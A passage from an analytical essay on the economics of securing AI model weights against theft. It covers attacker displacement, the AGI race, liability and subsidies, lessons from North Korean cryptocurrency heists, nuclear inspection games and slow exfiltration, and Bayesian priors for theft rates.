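Defenders who link signals can also discourage attacks that use several routes at once, because such attacks leave more clues. But Bono expects that a state that badly wants the target will switch to a simpler attack rather than give up.

He extends the argument to several defenders. Suppose two AI companies have equally valuable models, and a state will try to steal one of them, with a 10% chance of success at either (again illustrative). If it chooses at random, each company has a 5% chance of losing its weights. If the first company halves the chance of success at its site, the state goes to the second, whose risk rises to 10%. This protects the first company, but the state still has a 10% chance of getting a model.

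Sharing warnings would help both companies. Suppose a theft would cost its victim \$1 billion, and each company that shares its signals spends \$15 million to cut the chance of a successful theft at both companies by one percentage point. That saves each company \$10 million in expected losses. Neither has a reason to share on its own, because its own saving is less than the \$15 million it would spend, even though the combined saving of \$20 million is more. Bono concludes that companies will spend too much on private defence and too little on shared signals. He acknowledges that he hasn't derived this result from a game with several defenders.

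The argument about shared signals is stronger than the one about private defence. If the second company in the example also halves its chance of being robbed, the state has no easier target, and the overall chance of theft falls to 5%. Private defence can therefore reduce theft if every company with a comparable model improves its defences, and it may deter the state altogether.

Bono's results on linked signals assume that the routes are equally important and that the defender has already settled how well she links their signals. Majumdar and Chavan assume that the attacker can see the discovery and repair rates. Neither paper fits its model to data on weight theft, so they are better guides to what a company should consider than to how much it should spend.

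### Security and the race between developers

Better security could also change how fast companies and countries develop AI. Some politicians and company leaders think their country should be the first to build *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI that matches the most competent people at every intellectual task, and expect this to give it a decisive advantage over every rival. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reply that a lead may not last, partly because current security can't stop states from stealing the leader's weights. The thief would still need the skill to run and improve the model.

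A table of payoffs illustrates the decision. Only the order of the numbers matters. This version includes the added dangers of a race, such as war and loss of control over AI.

| One country's payoff | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| It holds back | 3 | 0 |
| It races | 4 | 1 |

Whatever its rival does, each country does better by racing, although both would prefer that neither raced. If the loser can steal the winner's model, the payoff for racing alone might fall from 4 to 2.5, and the payoff for falling behind might rise from 0 to 2 (these changes are illustrative). Each country would then do better by holding back, whatever its rival does. Strong security would restore the original payoffs and the incentive to race.

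One reply is that a secure lead gives a developer time to be careful. If a company finds its new model is dangerous and pauses to fix it, a rival who has stolen the model can carry on. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that much safety research is useful only if developers can slow down when it reveals a danger. Security makes slowing down easier, but a developer under pressure may use the lead to go faster instead.

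Theft may also spread unsafe use. A developer who steals a model without its safeguards, or without understanding its faults, could cause harm in both countries, but the payoffs with theft treat catching up as a gain for the loser. Security weak enough to let in a rival state also lets in criminals.

Better security can lead to a dangerous form of displacement, in which a country that can no longer catch up by stealing model weights may turn to more destructive methods. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect countries that fear falling behind to consider sabotage and even missile strikes on data centres.

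Evidence on how such a race might unfold comes mostly from simulations. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 games in which players acted as governments and AI companies. Theft of weights or research secrets was among the most common events, and several teams often reached the most advanced AI at the same time. The losing side often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its system. These results show how players behaved under rules the organisers wrote, and they don't establish that theft was why several teams finished together.

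The best outcomes in those games came from early trust-building and agreements with strict verification, though players often broke agreements in secret. If security does make racing more attractive, that is a reason to combine it with such agreements. Leaving weights easy to steal would slow a race only if developers expected theft and cared enough about losing their lead to hold back, and it would expose the weights to every other thief.

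### Who should pay

A company that counts only its own losses, as in the Gordon-Loeb rule, may turn down protection that would be worth buying for society. Suppose, for illustration, that a theft would cost the company \$1 billion and outsiders another \$9 billion, for example through cyberattacks, and that a control costing \$50 million a year would lower the yearly chance of theft from 5% to 3%. The control would save the company only \$20 million a year on average, so the company wouldn't buy it, even though it would save the company and outsiders together \$200 million a year.

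Displacement reduces the public benefit. If half the prevented thefts happened elsewhere instead, the control would still save \$100 million, and it would be worth its price unless more than three quarters of them moved. Companies are therefore likely to spend too little on protection when a theft would do this much harm to outsiders, even if some of that protection only diverts thieves to their competitors.

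One solution is to make the company pay for the harm. If it expected to pay the full \$9 billion, it would buy the control. But victims may never learn that an attacker used a stolen model, or whose model it was. In this example, liability works only if the company expects to pay in at least one theft in six. Liability also fails if the company can't afford the damages. If the company could pay only \$1 billion before going bankrupt, the control would be worth \$40 million a year to it, which is still too little to justify buying it. Forensic watermarks could help victims prove where a model came from, but liability would also give the company a reason to hide thefts.

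A government could instead require every leading developer to have the control. This would also prevent one company's defences from diverting thieves to another, but officials would have to know which controls work and update the rules as attackers improve. If the government paid part of the cost, the subsidy would have to be at least \$30 million a year in this example. A subsidy is reasonable when most of the benefit goes to the public, though a company might ask for money for protection it would have bought anyway.

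*AI Security Priorities* supports public investment in measures that companies can't justify commercially. More than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and other organisations ranked possible projects for the agenda. They put information sharing second in importance and partnerships between governments and companies sixth. The agenda discloses that several of its authors work for firms that sell AI security services and could profit from its recommendations. Independent reviewers checked it for bias.

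The experts' top-ranked measure was a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage by other states. A government can impose penalties that a company can't. Take the state that already has its hacking tools, for which an attempt costs \$1 million and success is worth \$150 million. If the victim's government could trace half of the attempts to the state and impose a \$20 million penalty for each one, the expected cost of an attempt would rise to \$11 million, and the break-even chance of success would rise from 0.7% to 7.3%. An attack with a 5% chance of getting past a company's defences would then no longer be worthwhile for the state.

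## Comparison with cryptocurrency, nuclear material and wildlife

Developers have almost no confirmed thefts of model weights to study, so they have to base their priors partly on thefts of other things. Cryptocurrency, nuclear material and wildlife each resemble model weights only in some ways.

| | Cryptocurrency | Nuclear material | Wildlife | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can the thief copy it? | No, though he can copy the key that controls it | No | No | Yes |
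| Can the owner see the loss? | Yes, often within minutes | Yes for a stolen container, not always for small amounts | Only if rangers find the snare or carcass | Often not |
| How often do thieves strike? | Hundreds of known hacks a year | About 22 reported thefts or attempts a year, for radioactive material of all kinds | Many times a season | No confirmed theft by outsiders, attempts unknown |
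| Can the owner get it back? | Partly, if someone freezes the coins in time | Sometimes | No | No, because copies may remain |
| How fast does it lose value? | No steady decline, but prices swing | Hardly at all for weapons material, within years for some medical and industrial sources | Slowly for ivory, within days for meat | Within months, as open models catch up |
| Who attacks? | Criminals and North Korean state groups | Mostly amateurs and opportunists | Poachers | States, criminals and insiders |

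### Cryptocurrency

Cryptocurrency exists as entries on a *blockchain*, a ledger that anyone can read. Whoever holds a wallet's secret key can send its coins, and the owner normally can't reverse the transfer. Exchanges, the companies that trade and store coins for customers, therefore keep very large sums behind a small number of keys. When a thief empties an exchange, the transfers are visible on the ledger, so the detection probability for a large theft is close to 1.

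North Korea has stolen about \$12.8 billion in cryptocurrency in 100 thefts since 2017, according to *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto*, a 30 October 2026 tally by the blockchain-analysis firm TRM Labs. Of that, \$7.4 billion was stolen in 2026, mostly in a single theft on 29 October, when about \$6.36 billion left the exchange Binance, most of it within 20 minutes. The FBI blamed North Korea two days later, according to Radcliffe (2026), *FBI Says North Korea Behind \$6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*. These totals are private estimates, and they vary. TRM Labs' figures imply that \$5.4 billion had been stolen by the end of 2025, while another firm, Chainalysis, estimated at least \$6.75 billion, according to The Straits Times' *North Korean hackers linked to crypto thefts among world's best, experts say*.

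Before Binance, the largest theft was from the exchange Bybit, which lost about \$1.5 billion in February 2025. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for \$1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributed it to a North Korean operation that the bureau calls TraderTraitor. Bybit kept the coins in a *cold wallet*, whose keys normally stay offline, and several employees had to sign each transfer. On the day of the theft, the security firm Trail of Bits thought the attackers had taken over the signers' own computers (*The \$1.5B Bybit Hack*, 2025).

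The attackers had started with a supplier, as samczsun explains in *Demystifying the North Korean Threat* (2025). Bybit's staff approved transfers through software from another company, Safe. According to the FBI's account in Fortune (2026), the attackers compromised a Safe developer's laptop. They then altered the software with code that activated only for Bybit's cold wallet. When the signers approved what looked like a routine transfer, they handed over control of the wallet.

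Every signature was genuine, so requiring more of them wouldn't have helped. Suppose a thief has a 10% chance of fooling any one signer. If three signers check the transfer independently, he fools all of them 0.1% of the time, but if they rely on the same altered screen, he may fool all three 10% of the time. An AI company that requires two people to approve any transfer of weights faces the same problem if both trust the same software.

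### From code to people

Trail of Bits saw the Bybit theft as displacement, in which attackers turned to employees and the computers that manage the money as exchanges improved their code. It cited the 2024 thefts of \$230 million from WazirX and \$50 million from Radiant Capital as earlier examples.

Thieves still attack code. TRM Labs' *H1 2026 Crypto Hacks Reach Record High* (2026) counted 207 hacks in the first half of 2026, of which 125 exploited flaws in *smart contracts*, programs that hold and move coins automatically. Attacks on keys, staff and signing systems accounted for about 15% of the hacks but 76% of the money lost. Less capable thieves may have stayed with code while the best-organised groups went after larger sums.

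North Korean groups also deceived employees long before Bybit. samczsun recounts that attackers worked for about a year to get into Bangladesh's central bank through its staff, then tried to steal nearly \$1 billion in 2016. 38 North's *From Digital Kleptocracy to Rogue Crypto-Superpower* describes how they then turned from banks to poorly secured Asian exchanges. They kept gaining access through people, but their target changed from bank transfers to exchanges' wallets and then to a supplier's signing software, so a defender who studied only the last theft would have protected the wrong system.

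### What Binance's attackers learnt from failure

The first known intrusion at Binance failed. In June 2026 an engineer downloaded a doctored version of Homebrew, a tool for installing software. ITPro's *Fake interviews, compromised laptops, and dodgy software packages* reports that the security team noticed and reset his credentials, but the attackers had already learnt about his job and his teammates. Over the next several months, Binance spotted 57 more threats that it believed came from North Korea. In September a fake recruiter persuaded another engineer to download a test assignment containing malware, which the company's security tools missed. The attackers used an internal AI tool from his laptop to reach two more engineers, one of them the June victim, and then waited more than a week before stealing the coins.

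This is Binance's own account, and Fakti.bg's *Binance reveals details of large-scale cyberattack* (2026) notes that the findings are preliminary. If they are correct, the attackers failed dozens of times before they succeeded. A defence that stops 98% of attempts has about a 70% chance of letting through at least one of 59, assuming the attempts are independent. The attackers also kept what they had learnt from the June intrusion after it was stopped, so Binance might have done better to give the engineer's role to someone else.

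An AI company can expect a determined state to approach its engineers and suppliers in similar ways, and the operation needn't be large. Experts quoted in The Straits Times' *North Korea's hackers supercharge crypto heists with AI skills* think TraderTraitor may have only a dozen or so members, although North Korea has thousands of other hackers. A team of that size working for several months is closer to RAND's OC3 than to OC5, so a company that plans its defences around the attacker's budget may underestimate a small state team.

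North Korea probably has more reason to persist against exchanges than most states have against AI companies. It kept about \$3.6 billion of the Binance money after others froze part of it. If the operation cost \$1 million (an illustrative figure), it needed only a 0.03% chance of success to break even, compared with 0.7% for the state in the earlier example about weights that had already built its tools. North Korea is also hard to punish. The FBI publicly blamed it for Bybit, and 20 months later, by the FBI's account, the same operation stole four times as much. Heavy sanctions have left it with little trade to lose, whereas a state that trades with its victim's country may be easier to deter.

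### What the cryptocurrency record leaves out

Analysts disagree about the number of thefts. For the first half of 2026, TRM Labs counted 207 hacks and losses of \$972 million. Blockaid counted 212 and more than \$1.1 billion, according to The Defiant (2026), and Global Ledger counted 224 and \$1.32 billion. These counts mostly cover companies and projects. Fortune (2025) cites 158,000 thefts from personal wallets in 2025. The *DPRK Crypto Threats Report* notes that some smaller thefts by North Korea also go uncounted. It cites a researcher's list of 263 thefts, compared with TRM Labs' 100.

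Failed attacks are even harder to count. Binance described the 57 threats only after it had lost the money, and an exchange that stops every attack has little reason to publish a list of them. An analyst who studies only the victims can learn how thieves got in but not how often the same methods fail.

Earlier attributions can also influence later ones. Samczsun writes that identifying Bybit's attackers was easy because only North Korea was known to have stolen billions from exchanges. If investigators assigned every huge theft to North Korea on that basis, its recorded share of thefts would grow even if another group had learnt to carry them out. Other evidence also linked North Korea to the Bybit theft, including connections between wallets and the FBI's own investigation. But a shared label doesn't identify the people involved, and IBTimes UK's *Who Is TraderTraitor?* (2026) points out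 that different individuals may have robbed Bybit and Binance.

A few thefts also account for most of the losses. In the first half of 2026, the average hack cost \$4.7 million, while the median hack cost only \$219,000. Total losses were less than half those of a year earlier, but TRM Labs warned at the time that they had fallen because no single enormous theft had occurred, not because the industry had become safer. Defenders can use this record to estimate how often thefts occur, but it is a poor guide to the size of the next one.

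### Inspection games

Governments have long worried about *diversion*, in which a country secretly takes material from its own nuclear plants to build a bomb. An *inspection game* models an inspector with limited resources and a state that may cheat. Melvin Dresher, a mathematician at RAND, analysed an early version in 1962 for arms-control treaties.

Suppose an inspector can make one visit in two months. The state can cheat once, in either month, and can see whether she has already visited. It gains 1 if it cheats in a month without a visit, loses 1 if she catches it, and gets 0 if it never cheats. If she visits in the first month with probability $p$, cheating that month gives the state an expected gain of $1 - 2p$. If the state waits, it can cheat safely in the second month whenever she has already visited, for an expected gain of $p$. She does best by making these two gains equal, so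 $p$ is 1/3 and the state can expect to gain 1/3.

If the inspector could hide her visits, she could pick either month with equal probability, and the state would expect to gain nothing by cheating. An intruder in a company's network may likewise see investigators search a server and start copying data once they finish. The company should therefore hide its searches where it can, and otherwise keep some in reserve.

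### False alarms and missed diversion

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear plants and checks their accounts of nuclear material. The opening stock plus receipts, minus shipments and the closing stock, should come to zero. It rarely does, because every measurement has some error. The inspector has to decide how large a shortfall should trigger an investigation.

Suppose the errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the state diverts an amount $M$. If she accepts a false-alarm probability of $\alpha$, she misses the diversion with probability

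$$\beta = \Phi\left(z_{1-\alpha} - \frac{M}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $z_{1-\alpha}$ is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability $\alpha$.

The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb. The table assumes that $\sigma$ is 4 kg. It also uses illustrative payoffs: the state gains 10 from an undetected diversion and loses 20 if it is caught.

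| False alarms per year | Chance of missing an 8 kg diversion | State's expected gain from diverting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 86% | 5.9 |
| 1% | 63% | −1.2 |
| 5% | 36% | −9.2 |
| 20% | 12% | −16.3 |

A test with a false-alarm rate of about 0.8% is just strict enough to deter this state. A stricter test would produce more false alarms without deterring it any further. At that setting the inspector would miss nearly two thirds of diversions, but the state still does not divert material because the penalty is twice what it would gain.

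When deterrence works, the state diverts nothing, so every alarm is false. The inspector will then be tempted to stop investigating alarms, and once she does, the state can divert material safely. She has to commit to investigating alarms she expects to be false, just as the store owner had to keep to her announced odds. An AI company's security team faces the same temptation after a year of false alarms.

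Accounting works badly at very large plants. If a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and its measurements are accurate to 1%, $\sigma$ is 80 kg. With a 5% false-alarm rate, the inspector would then detect an 8 kg diversion only about 6% of the time. Inspectors therefore also use seals and cameras.

### Slow diversion and slow exfiltration

A state can also take the material a little at a time. Suppose the inspector checks the accounts every month, and the monthly errors are independent and combine to the same 4 kg over a year. If the state takes all 8 kg in one month, the monthly check will almost certainly catch it. If it takes two thirds of a kilogram each month, monthly checks catch it only 22% of the time, with a total false-alarm rate of 5% per year. A single check of the whole year's accounts would catch it 64% of the time, but perhaps too late to stop the state from building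 a bomb. The inspector can use both methods, allotting half of the false-alarm rate to each, and still catch slow diversion at least 52% of the time.

The same calculation applies to a thief who sends out 1,000 GB of weights at 10 GB a day. Suppose normal daily traffic has a standard deviation of 50 GB (again illustrative). If the chance of a false alarm over 100 days is set at 5%, daily checks would catch him about 10% of the time, while a single check of the 100-day total would catch him 64% of the time. A company that limits outgoing data should therefore also keep long-running totals.

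The longer check depends on a good forecast of normal traffic. Random variation partly cancels out over 100 days, but a constant error accumulates. If honest customers use 10 GB a day more than the company expected, the total will look like the theft. A nuclear inspector can also measure what remains in the store, but copying weights removes nothing, so the company can check only what goes out.

Speed matters more to a thief copying an AI model than to a state diverting plutonium. If the thief slows to 2.5 GB a day, a check of the total over all 400 days catches him only 26% of the time. But after 400 days, downloadable models may be better than the one he is copying, whereas plutonium would have lost almost none of its value.

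### The nuclear incident record

From 1993 to 2025, countries reported 4,626 incidents to the IAEA's database of nuclear and other radioactive material outside official control. Of these, 730 were thefts or attempted thefts, according to Nuclear News' *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026). Physics Today reports that most of the material couldn't be used in a bomb and that only 14% of the incidents involved nuclear material.

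Nearly 55% of the thefts took place during authorised transport, and in the past decade the share was close to 70%. The material is still missing in more than 59% of the transport thefts, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Material is easier to steal once it leaves a guarded site. The same may be true of model weights when a developer sends them to a partner or another data centre, as the LLaMA leak suggests.

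The motives are often unclear. Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026) gives 359 incidents as probably connected with trafficking or malicious use, and 24% as undetermined. The IAEA's page on its *Incident and Trafficking Database (ITDB)* explains that a case is undetermined when the country's report doesn't contain enough information to judge intent. If all the undetermined cases were malicious, the 359 would rise to about 1,470, four times as many. For 2024 alone, the IAEA (2025) reported 147 incidents, of which three were probably connected with trafficking or malicious use and 21 were undetermined, so the number of malicious cases could be eight times as high.

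Countries also report voluntarily. Only 36 countries reported the 189 incidents for 2019, according to Power Technology. A state that diverts its own material is unlikely to report itself, so the database mainly covers thefts by others. According to BusinessLive's *Trafficking of radioactive material limited, IAEA data shows* (2024), the IAEA considers most traffickers "amateur" or opportunistic, and had seen no better-organised case for almost a decade. As with a company that knows of no thefts, this record can't show whether professionals stayed away, failed or went unnoticed.

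### Wildlife

Poaching provides the richest data on repeated attacks, because rangers can record many of the poachers' choices in one season and change patrols to see how they respond. A company defending model weights can borrow the structure of models built for poaching, such as SHARP and PAWS, but it has no reason to expect that any of the parameter values for poachers will also fit a state intelligence service.

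### Choosing a prior for model weights

A company can use different comparison cases for different parts of its risk.

| Parameter | Best outside evidence | Should it inform the prior? |
|---|---|---|
| Ways in | Cryptocurrency | Yes, especially for staff, suppliers and internal tools |
| Persistence after failure | Cryptocurrency | Yes, but North Korea's incentives are unusually strong |
| Attempts per year | Cryptocurrency | Only as a rough guide |
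| Chance of success | None | No, the company should test its own defences |
| Detection probability | None | No, the company should stage its own thefts |
| Response to patrols and past results | Wildlife | The form of the model, not its values |
| False alarms against missed thefts | Nuclear safeguards | The formula, with the company's own traffic data |
| Loss, recovery and decline in value | None | No, these depend on copying and on rival models |

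The attempt rate and the chance of success have to use the same definition of an attempt. If each threat that Binance spotted was a separate attempt, attackers made about 59 and succeeded once, a rate of 1.7%. If all the threats belonged to one campaign, attackers made one attempt and it succeeded, a rate of 100%. Either way the result is one theft. But an analyst who multiplied 59 attempts by the success rate of whole campaigns would get 59 thefts.

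The theft rate depends on the *reference class*, the group of cases the analyst treats as comparable. TRM Labs names five thefts, including Bybit and Binance, that account for \$9.1 billion of North Korea's total since 2017. If 20 companies were rich enough to attract such an operation throughout that period, the rate was about 0.03 thefts per company per year. If only five were, it was about 0.10. Both company counts are illustrative, and nobody publishes an agreed list. Any group an analyst builds around these five thefts will also give a biased rate, because the thefts stand out for their size.

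The analyst can combine reference classes. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that weights are stolen as often as coins at a large exchange, 0.1 times a year, or as often as well-guarded nuclear material, 0.001 times a year (both rates are illustrative). Her prior mean is then about 0.05 thefts a year per developer. Suppose ten developers then go four years without a known theft by outsiders. If the public would learn of 30% of thefts, Bayes' rule lowers the probability of the higher rate from 50% to 23%, and her estimate falls to 0.024 a year.

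If she assumed that weight thefts, like cryptocurrency thefts, are almost always detected, the same quiet years would lower her estimate to 0.003. If the public learns of only 5% of weight thefts, the estimate stays at 0.046, about 16 times as high. She can therefore take a starting rate from the exchanges, with a wide margin for error, but she has to estimate separately what share of weight thefts would become public.
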